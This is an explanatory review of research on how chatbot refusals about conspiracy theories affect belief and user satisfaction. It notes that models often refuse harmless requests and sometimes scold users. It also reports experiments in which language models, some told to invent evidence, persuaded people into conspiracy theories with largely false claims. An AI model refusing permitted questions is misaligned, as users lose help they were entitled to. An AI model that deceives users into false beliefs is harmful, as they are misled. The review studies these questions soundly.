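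Some people are also more prone to reactance than others, whatever the situation. Leonard and Philippe found that such people tended to endorse more conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and *Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults* also found a link between reactance and conspiracy beliefs in an American survey. These correlations make it plausible that a refusal would affect these users most, but neither study tested the effect of a refusal.

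### Moderation and fact-checking on social media

Social media are a closer parallel to chatbots, since a company decides what users see and often does not explain why. *Why Content Moderation Fuels Conspiracy Mentality in Some Contexts but Not Others* (2026) surveyed 1,188 people in the United States and 1,192 in China about moderation that platforms do not clearly explain. Americans who perceived more censorship reported more uncertainty, less sense of control and a greater desire to work things out for themselves, all of which were associated with a more conspiratorial view of the world. The links through uncertainty and the desire to work things out were much weaker in China. The researchers suggest that this reflects "adaptive resignation", in which people who live with strict control of information get used to not knowing.

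The paper describes moderation as "fueling" a conspiratorial mindset, but surveys could just as easily find this pattern if conspiratorial people are quicker to see censorship. The result on control also fits poorly with the Polish survey, in which a lack of control did not predict conspiracy belief.

An experiment on Facebook avoids the problem of telling cause from effect. In *Conspiracy or Public Service?* (2026), Phillips and colleagues showed 2,409 American Facebook users either a generic fact-check or a login screen in the days before the 2024 election. The fact-check had no overall effect on conspiracy beliefs, but it increased belief in conspiracies about Facebook among people who identified strongly as conservative and already had a conspiratorial outlook. Those beliefs concern the company, not the claims a fact-checker might reject. A fact-check also adds information, while a refusal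 withholds it, so a refusal could well have a different effect.

### Why the results differ

Trust in whoever withholds the information explains much of the disagreement. Kuru and Zhang describe Singapore as a high-trust society and expect that accusations of censorship might work better in a polarized one. The same explanation fits the exception in the 1975 experiment, in which students who rejected a view moved no closer to it after a liked and supposedly expert group censored it. People also distrust different institutions. In one experiment with a fictional story, liberals were more likely to see a conspiracy when the villain was a company than when it was part of the government. This is another reason to doubt that it is always conservatives who take withholding as a sign of truth.

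Prior belief is harder to separate from trust, because people who believe that a government hides things usually distrust it too. Prior belief also affects how far a refusal moves people, even when they all interpret it in the same way. If a refusal doubles the odds, it moves someone from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95%, so an undecided person moves further than a skeptic or a committed believer. Conservatives in Parker's headline study may have started so high on the scale that they had little room to rise.

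Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of black boxes did not vary with people's predisposition to believe in conspiracies, whereas the Facebook experiment found an effect only in particular groups. The difference may lie in what participants saw. Black boxes visibly hide something, and almost anyone can wonder what is under them. A fact-check looks like censorship only to someone who already sees fact-checkers as censors. If so, people should react to an unexplained refusal more as they do to black boxes, and suspicion of it could be fairly widespread.

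The political setting affects what censorship usually means and how surprising it is. In an online survey experiment in China, respondents found news more credible if they believed the state had censored it. This was somewhat reasonable, since the Chinese state does censor accurate reports. But when a government also censors trivial or nonpolitical material, people may come to see censorship as routine and object to it less, which would make each instance a weaker sign of truth. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* found that, at the same level of distrust in scientists, people in less democratic countries believed more in conspiracy theories about science. This correlation between countries doesn't show whether censorship is the reason.

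The studies also differ in whether people experienced a restriction themselves or only heard about one. In *Rage or rationality*, Zhang, Tandoc and Han note that experiencing censorship can make people resist it, but that the effect on those who only witness or learn of it has been less clear. *Knowing is disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control reduced people's support for it, though support for censorship fell less than support for surveillance.

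Someone who only hears about censorship also has to decide whether to believe the person reporting it. The writer of a headline about forbidden knowledge wants readers to click, and the Singaporean participants may have recognized a familiar sales pitch. The students in the 1970s experiments heard about the censorship from an experimenter who had no obvious reason to make it up, and did not get to hear the speech. This may partly explain why most of them moved toward the censored view while the Singaporeans moved slightly away.

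### Which differences carry over to a chatbot

Trust probably matters for chatbots as it does for governments, because users have to guess at the motives of both. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with Americans who held a misconception about economic policy. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who had been warned that it favored the party they opposed. The experiment tested answers, not refusals, but a user who expects bias in an answer is likely to see it in a refusal too.

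Users with different politics start with different expectations. In a trial of a chatbot that gives voters information about parties, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) found that the odds that a participant would perceive bias were 32% higher with each step to the right on the political scale. Conservatives may therefore be quicker to suspect a refusal. But a chatbot usually belongs to a large company, which liberals may distrust at least as much as conservatives do. Users who suspect a refusal will probably blame whichever of the developer, the operator and the government they already trusted least.

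The effect of prior belief also applies to AI refusals, since it follows from Bayes' rule whatever the medium. Many of the people most likely to ask whether a missile hit Flight 800 may be undecided, and their beliefs can shift the most.

The political setting is less directly comparable. American users of DeepSeek may see its refusals about Chinese politics as censorship, while Chinese users may be too used to such refusals to give them much thought. Users' habits could also make them more suspicious of refusals by American companies' chatbots. Leading chatbots have refused less since 2024, so a refusal about a plane crash is now more unusual and more likely to need an explanation. But some users may be refused more often than others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that on contested political topics one system took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly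 conservative users, but refused 97% of all other users. If liberals and conservatives reacted differently to that system, this could be because it treated them differently.

A chatbot user sees the refusal directly, rather than reading someone else's accusation of censorship in capital letters. Suspecting that such an accusation is a sales pitch may have protected participants in Singapore, but it would not help someone who can see that the chatbot has declined to answer. But a direct refusal gives the user no claim or argument to be persuaded by, while participants in most of these studies were shown the supposedly censored claim.

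That changes when someone posts a screenshot of the refusal and comments that the truth about Flight 800 is being kept from us. People who see the post, much like Parker's participants, see an accusation of censorship and often the claim itself. The tone will put some of them off. But a genuine screenshot is better evidence that something was withheld than the forbidden headlines were.

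## What refusing gives up and what it prevents

A refusal gives up little if the answer would have been vague or wrong, but it may give up a lot if the chatbot would have explained the evidence to someone who suspects a missile brought down TWA Flight 800. Researchers have measured how much such explanations change people's minds, mostly by having people who believe a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI system. They have also found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories, which is a serious argument for refusing.

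### How a debunking dialogue works

In a debunking dialogue, an AI system uses evidence to answer the reasons a person gives for believing a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reports two main experiments with 2,190 American believers.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence they thought supported it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers left out anyone who gave a rating below 50. The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo the person's reasons and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and then the participant rated the statement again.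 A control group talked with the same model about an unrelated topic.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after 10 days and after two months, and average belief had not risen.

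The effect was smaller among people with little trust in AI or in institutions, and among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, for whom it was about 6 points. The people most likely to read something sinister into a refusal may therefore be those who would gain least from an answer, though on average even they gained something.

Ordinary chatbot use is quite different from this study. The participants had agreed to take part, and GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to change their minds. Someone who asks about Flight 800 at home may read one reply and close the window.

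### Taking the dialogue apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran an experiment with 1,290 believers, changing one feature of the dialogue at a time to find out which ones change belief. The table leaves out two versions that changed only how the researchers measured belief.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; the model argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
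| Inform only | The model had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants heard that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts | The model called the theory false but had to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

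Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so some of the smaller gaps may be real too. An instruction to avoid facts also removes sources and precise detail, so it is hard to say which omission made the difference. But when the researchers asked people who had changed their minds what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

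Without evidence, the model relied on stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. This is close to an explained refusal that appeals to the feelings of victims' families, except that the model also said the theory was false. This version lowered belief about a third as much as the standard version. Some of that drop may not be a real effect, since high ratings tend to fall slightly when people answer the same question twice. Even so, average belief did not rise when an AI contradicted believers without giving them evidence.

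The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the full dialogue's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

This makes the findings much more relevant to everyday use. A chatbot can lower belief in a conspiracy theory without having a long conversation or trying to persuade anyone, but it seems to need the person's reasons for believing the theory. The single message replied to reasons that participants had already written out, whereas a user who types "Was TWA Flight 800 shot down by a Navy missile?" gives the chatbot much less to answer.

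### When the news is a few days old

In July 2024, Meta's chatbot declined questions about the attempt on Donald Trump's life. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the opposite policy that month. Their experiment used a language model to discuss the shooting and recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views of it. They repeated the experiment with 1,042 people in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

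About half of the participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against it. The others either read a list of 15 checked facts about the event or talked with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the talk about pets after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk killing. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list, respectively.

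By subtraction, the list itself lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Redirecting users to a general page of facts may therefore achieve very little of what a conversation would have, even if they read the page.

The public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot Trump, so Gemini had little evidence to offer. It spent fewer sentences on facts than it did in dialogues about older theories, and more on urging caution, for example by pointing out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot. The dialogue still lowered belief in a conspiracy. It did not raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there hardly was one yet.

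Meta still had reason to worry about errors. Both shootings happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers had to add a summary of confirmed facts, debunked rumors and open questions to Gemini's instructions. Even with this summary and permission to search the web, Gemini wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Meta's chatbot had made a similar mistake about the Trump shooting. A company that wants its chatbot to discuss breaking news has to supply facts and keep them up to date. Until it can, refusing may be the better choice.

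The dialogues may also have made some people less suspicious of later events, but the evidence is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, police found a gunman on Trump's property. Compared with the other participants, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment showed no such effect on belief in theories about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

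### Whether reflection is enough

A refusal would give up much less if people could talk themselves out of a conspiracy theory, and one study suggests that some can. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,036 Americans and picked a conspiracy theory that each believer agreed with, though most weren't certain it was true. Some participants then talked to a chatbot that practiced "street epistemology", which means asking people how they arrived at a belief without arguing against it. The chatbot asked about their reasons and doubts and offered no facts. Other participants had no chatbot and wrote down either their reasons for believing the theory or their reservations about it.

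Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Listing their own reservations reduced people's belief at least as much as talking to the chatbot did.

However, every group did some reflection, so there is no way to know how far the ratings would have fallen without it. The researchers had chosen theories that participants rated above the midpoint, and such ratings are likely to drop somewhat when participants rate the theories again. The chatbot also withheld what seems to make debunking dialogues work.

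*Just the Facts* tested this more directly. In most versions of the experiment, participants wrote out their evidence before first rating their belief, but one group rated it first. If writing out the evidence had weakened people's beliefs, starting ratings should have been clearly lower in the usual order. They averaged 80.5 in the usual order and 82.5 in the other, and the difference was not significant. The dialogue then lowered belief by 10.3 points in the group that rated first, about as much as in the standard version. Participants were listing reasons for their belief rather than doubts about it, so this does not rule out an effect of reflection, but reflection is unlikely to explain most of the dialogues' effect.

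Reflection also doesn't selectively weaken false beliefs. When Meyer and colleagues had another group reflect on statements about food, such as that spicy food benefits the metabolism, agreement fell about as much as it did for conspiracy theories. The third of participants who were most inclined to see conspiracies did not change their minds significantly after any of the tasks. By contrast, the most conspiratorial tenth of participants in the 2024 debunking dialogues moved by 9 points, though the two studies measured this inclination differently.

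The reply "I can't answer that" doesn't include a request for users to examine their doubts. Users who do start reflecting may well think about why the chatbot refused.

### Persuasion in the wrong direction

An AI system that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory can probably also argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In the first three, 2,724 participants talked to versions of GPT-4o. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly chose whether the model would argue for or against it.

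The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after they heard the arguments in favor.

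Newer models did not reliably behave better. Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 16 to 23 points in early 2026 under instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. When they argued for a theory, 82% of Grok's checked claims were false, as were 89% of Gemini's and 41% of Claude's.

Requiring the model to tell the truth helped only partly. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it agreed to promote a theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. Carefully selected true statements can mislead. For example, a chatbot could argue for the missile theory by saying only that many witnesses saw a streak of light and that nobody is certain what ignited the fuel tank.

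At the end of the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a new conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. But this correction came within minutes, from the same researchers who had arranged the deception, and a user at home would have to find one alone. Arguing for a theory also had less effect on what people would say in public than arguing against it. The share of participants willing to post in support of a theory rose by at most 9 percentage points after an AI argued for it, and fell by 24 points after an AI argued against it.

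### Refusing a task and refusing a subject

These results are a good reason for a chatbot to refuse to write propaganda for a conspiracy theory, but a much weaker reason to refuse to discuss it. If a user asks for an article arguing that the Navy shot down Flight 800, the chatbot can decline to write it and still explain what the witnesses saw and why investigators blamed the fuel tank. If it also turns away someone who only wants to know whether there was a missile, that person doesn't get the correction.

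GPT-4o sometimes made this distinction on its own. When it was told both to promote a theory and to tell the truth, it didn't really try to promote the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, about as much as when the model was told to debunk the theory.

That figure needs caution because it comes from only about 60 conversations, and GPT-4o's refusals determined which ones. The model may have refused mostly when theories had very little support, and those would also be the easiest to argue people out of. It may also have refused more often when a participant had described the theory with obvious doubts. Belief might have fallen less if the researchers had picked 60 conversations at random and made the model argue against the theory in each.

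GPT-5.2 provides better evidence. The fourth experiment randomly assigned each participant a model and the side it was told to take. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, simply refused in 15.6% and complied in 21.4%. Across all of these conversations, without selecting those in which the model disobeyed, belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. Belief rose by at least 16 points among people who talked to the other three models under the same instructions.

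A model that declines the task but discusses the subject therefore leaves people much better informed than one that complies. The experiment provides weaker evidence of how much better it does than a model that only says "I can't help with that", because no group talked to a model that always refused. GPT-5.2 probably gave plain refusals in about 25 conversations, too few to conclude much from.

The participants also didn't know that the researchers had instructed the model to promote the theory, so to them an AI had disagreed with their view, not disobeyed an instruction. But someone who asks for an article about the Navy's guilt and gets an explanation of fuel vapor instead knows that the chatbot has refused their request, and may be annoyed enough to ignore the explanation.

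### How good an answer has to be

A chatbot may repeat a falsehood it has found online. This danger is more common than an operator instructing it to promote conspiracy theories, which few would do. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies and debunked them in the rest.

The GPT-4o results allow a rough estimate of whether answers of that quality are better than silence. Suppose that a correct answer lowers belief by 12.1 points and a false one raises it by 13.7, as in the first experiment, and that a refusal changes nothing. The average effect of answering is then:

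(35% × 13.7) − (65% × 12.1) = −3.1 points

Answering still does slightly better than refusing, but it would do worse if fewer than about 53% of the answers were correct. On an old and well-documented subject such as Flight 800, a chatbot might be right 95% of the time, and belief would fall by an average of 10.8 points. If refusals themselves raise belief, answering looks even better.

Both effects would probably be smaller in ordinary use, since the model was instructed to persuade. The average also doesn't show how many people ended up worse off. At NewsGuard's rates, about a third of users would end up believing the false claim more than before, and a company might reasonably feel more responsible for misleading them than for failing to correct the others. This is probably the strongest argument for refusing, and it applies mainly to subjects the chatbot often gets wrong.

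An answer can also be too even-handed. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, describes two small studies of a chatbot that offered summaries of eight articles on climate change, four reflecting mainstream science and four including claims that climate change is a hoax. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted this chatbot more than other people did. In the first study, they also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warned that the balance that made the chatbot appealing could create a false equivalence and legitimize misinformation. An answer about the missile theory should therefore include the witnesses' reports without suggesting that the evidence is evenly split.

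### Repeating the claim

Any discussion of a conspiracy theory has to mention it, and people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. In *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories* (Béna, Rihet and colleagues, 2023), 299 French speakers rated how interesting they found various statements, then judged whether those statements and some new ones were true. They called 22% of the repeated conspiracy statements true, compared with 19% of the new ones. For uncertain trivia, the figures were 79% and 65%. The effect on conspiracy statements was small, but it came from a single repetition and did not depend on how conspiratorial people generally were.

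Researchers who ask about conspiracy theories may spread them by asking. In *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, Clifford and Sullivan (2023) surveyed American adults several times over a week. Some questions gave only a conspiratorial explanation of an event and asked whether people agreed. Seeing such a question once raised the share who endorsed the theory a week later by 3.2 percentage points, from a baseline of about 21%. Questions that also offered an ordinary explanation did not significantly increase belief in the conspiracy, and more people went on to reject it. An earlier study by the same researchers found no effect of exposure, though they considered its design weaker.

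For chatbots, this argument is more about how to answer than whether to answer. A user who asks whether a missile hit Flight 800 has just typed the claim, so reading it again adds little. An answer that explains the fuel tank explosion resembles the survey questions with two explanations. A refusal may be closer to the harmful kind of question, because "I can't discuss whether the Navy shot down Flight 800" repeats the claim without offering another explanation.

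Worrying about repeating a theory is more justified when the user has never heard of it. If someone asks only when the plane crashed, a chatbot that mentions the missile theory introduces the idea, and nobody loses anything if the chatbot leaves it out.

### Claims that nobody answers

Many people who ask about a conspiracy theory have already heard someone argue for it. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) examines what happens when such an argument goes unanswered. In six online experiments, with 1,773 people according to Nieman Lab, audiences encountered someone who denied the science on a subject such as vaccination. If nobody responded, people came to view what the science recommended less favorably and were less inclined to do it.

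Two kinds of response reduced the damage. A topic rebuttal gives the established facts, while a technique rebuttal exposes the methods that deniers use to mislead, according to Scientific American. A chatbot asked about Flight 800 could describe the evidence for a fuel-tank explosion or, if a documentary shows only the witnesses who support its theory, point that out. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that combining the two kinds of rebuttal worked better than using one. They also found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among groups that seemed likely to resist them, such as American conservatives on a subject that divides the parties.

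In these experiments, the denier's message did the harm, and the expert's silence left it uncorrected. A refusal does the same for a user who has just watched a film about the missile. Someone who asks out of idle curiosity has heard no such argument and loses less. The comparison is also imperfect because a user can see that the chatbot has declined and may start to wonder why, while an audience may not notice that an expert is absent.

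### Looking elsewhere

Some users will look for an answer elsewhere after a refusal. The stock reply that Gemini gave to political questions in 2024 suggested trying Google Search. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching online to check a false story often makes people more likely to believe it. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that in one experiment 3,006 people judged the accuracy of recent news stories. Those whom the researchers encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. Four further experiments had consistent results.

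The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but they found no consistent increase for true stories from mainstream sources. The problem seems to come from what people find, so it should vary with the subject.

Flight 800 may be one of the safer subjects to refuse. People who search for it can find almost 30 years of reporting, including the official accident report, though they may also find the documentary. The news stories in these experiments were recent, and reliable coverage of a new false claim can take time to appear. Yet developers have been especially inclined to make their chatbots refuse questions about breaking news and elections. Someone turned away by Meta's chatbot in the days after the Trump shooting would have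 been searching when there were many rumors and nobody knew much about the gunman.

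## What experiments on chatbot refusals have measured

Researchers have tested how people react to chatbot refusals since at least 2024. They have measured frustration, satisfaction, trust and which of two replies people prefer. People consistently rate refusals below answers, and they tend to most dislike refusals that give no reason. None of these studies measured whether a refusal changed people's beliefs about the subject they asked about.

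### Ratings of different refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) made the earliest comparison in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, with one study on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and another on requests that policy restricted. In each, participants rated four styles of denial. The "baseline" style was a brief, direct refusal without a reason. The "factual" style explained the refusal by citing the model's limits, the "opinionated" style explained why the request was inappropriate, and the "diverting" style redirected the conversation. Participants found the baseline denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting one.

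Zheng and colleagues added partial compliance to the comparison and gave participants a motive for each request. Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, privacy and false information. Participants asked each chatbot two prepared questions, one for an innocent purpose and one for a malicious one. For example, a participant might ask "How do vaccines work?" as a medical student, or as a speechwriter who planned to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful. The chatbot displayed a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. Every participant rated four full answers and one refusal of each kind, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

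The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Kind of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
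| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance did best of the four refusals on every measure, and direct refusal did worst. Compared with a full answer, direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Zheng and colleagues describe this difference as a reduction in negative perceptions of more than half. Explained refusals and redirections got similar ratings except on transparency.

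The transparency rating comes closest to measuring suspicion. Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose". Compared with a direct refusal, giving a reason raised this rating by 1.53 points but raised the helpfulness rating by only 0.60, so a reason seems to make a chatbot look more open but not much more helpful. Still, someone can find "I can't answer that" opaque without thinking anyone is hiding the truth.

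Partial compliance got the highest transparency rating of the four, although it is the only one that does not admit to withholding anything. Participants seem to have noticed that the reply fell short without seeing it as secretive. On how far the chatbot had done what they asked, they rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer and a direct refusal 4.18 points below.

None of the five questions in the false-information category, which sounds the most relevant to conspiracy theories, asked whether a disputed claim was true. They were about balanced diets, vaccines, inflation, alien life and high-return investments. The category of the question explained 0.5% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the replies, while the kind of reply explained 22%. Zheng and colleagues do not break down the false-information results by kind of refusal, and a breakdown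 would have been imprecise because only about 120 people saw each kind in that category.

Participants' assigned motives made little difference overall. Even those assigned a malicious motive preferred a full answer, and participants rated direct refusals as less ethically appropriate than full answers (3.60 versus 5.96). Every question appeared harmless, which makes these results less alarming.

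Developers may be training models to refuse in the ways people like least. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which score possible replies and are used to train chatbots. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. The nine chatbots in the study rarely used partial compliance.

The role-play is a more serious limitation, because a participant pretending to be a medical student does not need to know how vaccines work and loses nothing when the chatbot refuses. Reactance should be stronger when people care about the freedom being blocked, so these ratings could understate how a curious user would react.

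### Choices between two real replies

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type their own requests, see replies from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 49,938 of these comparisons to study refusals. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier's labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the replies not used in training.

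Pasch separated ethical refusals, which concern safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks some information or ability. For example, a model without live data cannot give the current price of gold. Pasch also counted "disclaimers", in which the model raises one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway.

| Kind of reply | Number | Comparisons won | Won against an ordinary answer |
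|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 25% |

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, lost 33% and tied the rest. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the replies, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. An ethical disclaimer, in which the model expresses a concern and then answers, reduced it by only 7 points.

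It is harder to say why people disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment of the user. But people were not randomly assigned the two kinds of refusal, and Pasch did not adjust for the subject of the request. Someone who asks for the price of gold can easily see why a model without live data has to decline. But 70% of the ethical refusals followed requests that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful, such as requests for lighthearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. People may have disliked ethical refusals more partly because some of them were unwarranted.

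People were a little more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was clearly harmful. These refusals won 11% of the time after flagged requests and 7% after the others. A question about whether a missile hit TWA Flight 800 would presumably not be flagged, so users would probably judge a refusal to answer it harshly.

Among ethical refusals, a reply that was longer by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much values vary) was 9 percentage points more likely to win, a large difference when the average win rate was 8%. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the request also did slightly better. The longer refusals may have won because they contained more help, but Pasch did not measure what the extra words were about.

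Everyone who saw a refusal on Chatbot Arena also saw another model's reply, which was usually an answer, so they could be annoyed by the refusal and still learn what they wanted to know. We therefore can't tell from their choices what people do when they get only a refusal. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) use data from the same site, now called LMArena, to model how users decide whether to make risky requests and which model they prefer for them. This is closer to studying where refused users go next, but it doesn't measure what they end up believing.

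### Repeated refusals and false answers

A chatbot that never refuses will sometimes give false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether 599 people in the United States would rather have a false answer or none. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with a reply to each. Some replies were correct, and others were "hallucinations", false answers that the researchers had prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write.

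Nahar and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of about 120. In one group, the AI always answered. In two groups it refused 2 of the 18 questions, and in the other two it refused 4. The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question". For one group in each pair, the AI also gave a reason, either that it could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

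Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones on a 5-point scale, so they had not simply mistaken the false answers for true ones.

Reasons helped only when refusals were rare:

| Refusals out of 18 replies | Satisfaction with a refusal, no reason (1–5) | Satisfaction with a refusal, reason given (1–5) |
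|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for frequent refusals. Repetition could also explain the result, because participants who got four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, and a reason that sounds sincere the first time can sound automatic the second. A chatbot that gave a different, specific reason each time might do better, but the experiment did not test one. Even four refusals in 18 is not many for someone who keeps asking about a forbidden subject.

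Participants disliked the refusals without thinking less of the AI as a whole. The five groups' final ratings of its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities did not differ significantly. But people with a strong "need for cognitive closure" (a preference for definite answers over uncertainty) rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones.

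Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated an AI's answers as equally accurate whether or not it had refused other questions. There was no sign that admitting it can't answer some questions makes an AI seem more careful, and so more credible, when it does answer.

That result also counts against the opposite worry, that refusing one question makes a chatbot's later answers less convincing. But the evidence is limited. The questions came in random order, so the researchers could not test how a refusal affected the answer right after it. They also left out questions about politics, religion and other polarizing topics. An AI that says it is unable to answer a finance question gives people little reason to suspect a cover-up, and the result could be quite different for questions about Flight 800.

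Not all the reasons for refusing in this experiment would suit a conspiracy theory either. A chatbot that declined to discuss the missile because it had "found conflicting information" would suggest that the evidence was evenly divided. A user might then find the theory more credible, even without resenting the refusal.

### Reasons that sound like a scolding

People can interpret the same reason for a refusal quite differently. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to refuse ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, such as a request for a plot outline. Each refusal explained what an AI lacks, argued that the request was inappropriate to make of an AI, and suggested other activities. The researchers varied the tone from inspirational to openly critical and interviewed the writers about their reactions.

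The writers generally wanted a refusal to include both a reason and an alternative. They disagreed about the argument that their request was inappropriate. Some who thought of the AI as a tool found it "scolding" and preferred the factual explanation, which one called "humbler". Others, who wanted a sympathetic collaborator, found the same kind of argument "caring". A few liked being provoked. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened to an airliner probably wants a tool, so giving a moral reason for refusing seems risky. The study interviewed only 22 writers at length, so it can show that such reactions occur but not how common they are.

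Qin and colleagues asked writers whether they would reflect on a refusal or instead ignore it or get around it, for example by using a different AI system. They treated willingness to reflect as a sign that a writer accepted the refusal. This is one of the few studies to consider what people would do after a refusal, although it relies on self-reports.

Models now usually give moral reasons when they refuse harmful requests, and they rarely soften these refusals. In the sample collected by Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, whereas those from early 2026 apologized in 0–4%. No model hedged its refusals. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described what the user wanted as wrong. Li and colleagues warn that users may feel shamed or provoked, but they studied only the models' replies,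 not users' reactions.

The change also makes the older ratings harder to apply to current models. Zheng and colleagues' participants read refusals by GPT-4o, which had an unusually brief style. A current model's refusal of the same question may be longer and more judgmental, and people could find it either more open or more insulting.

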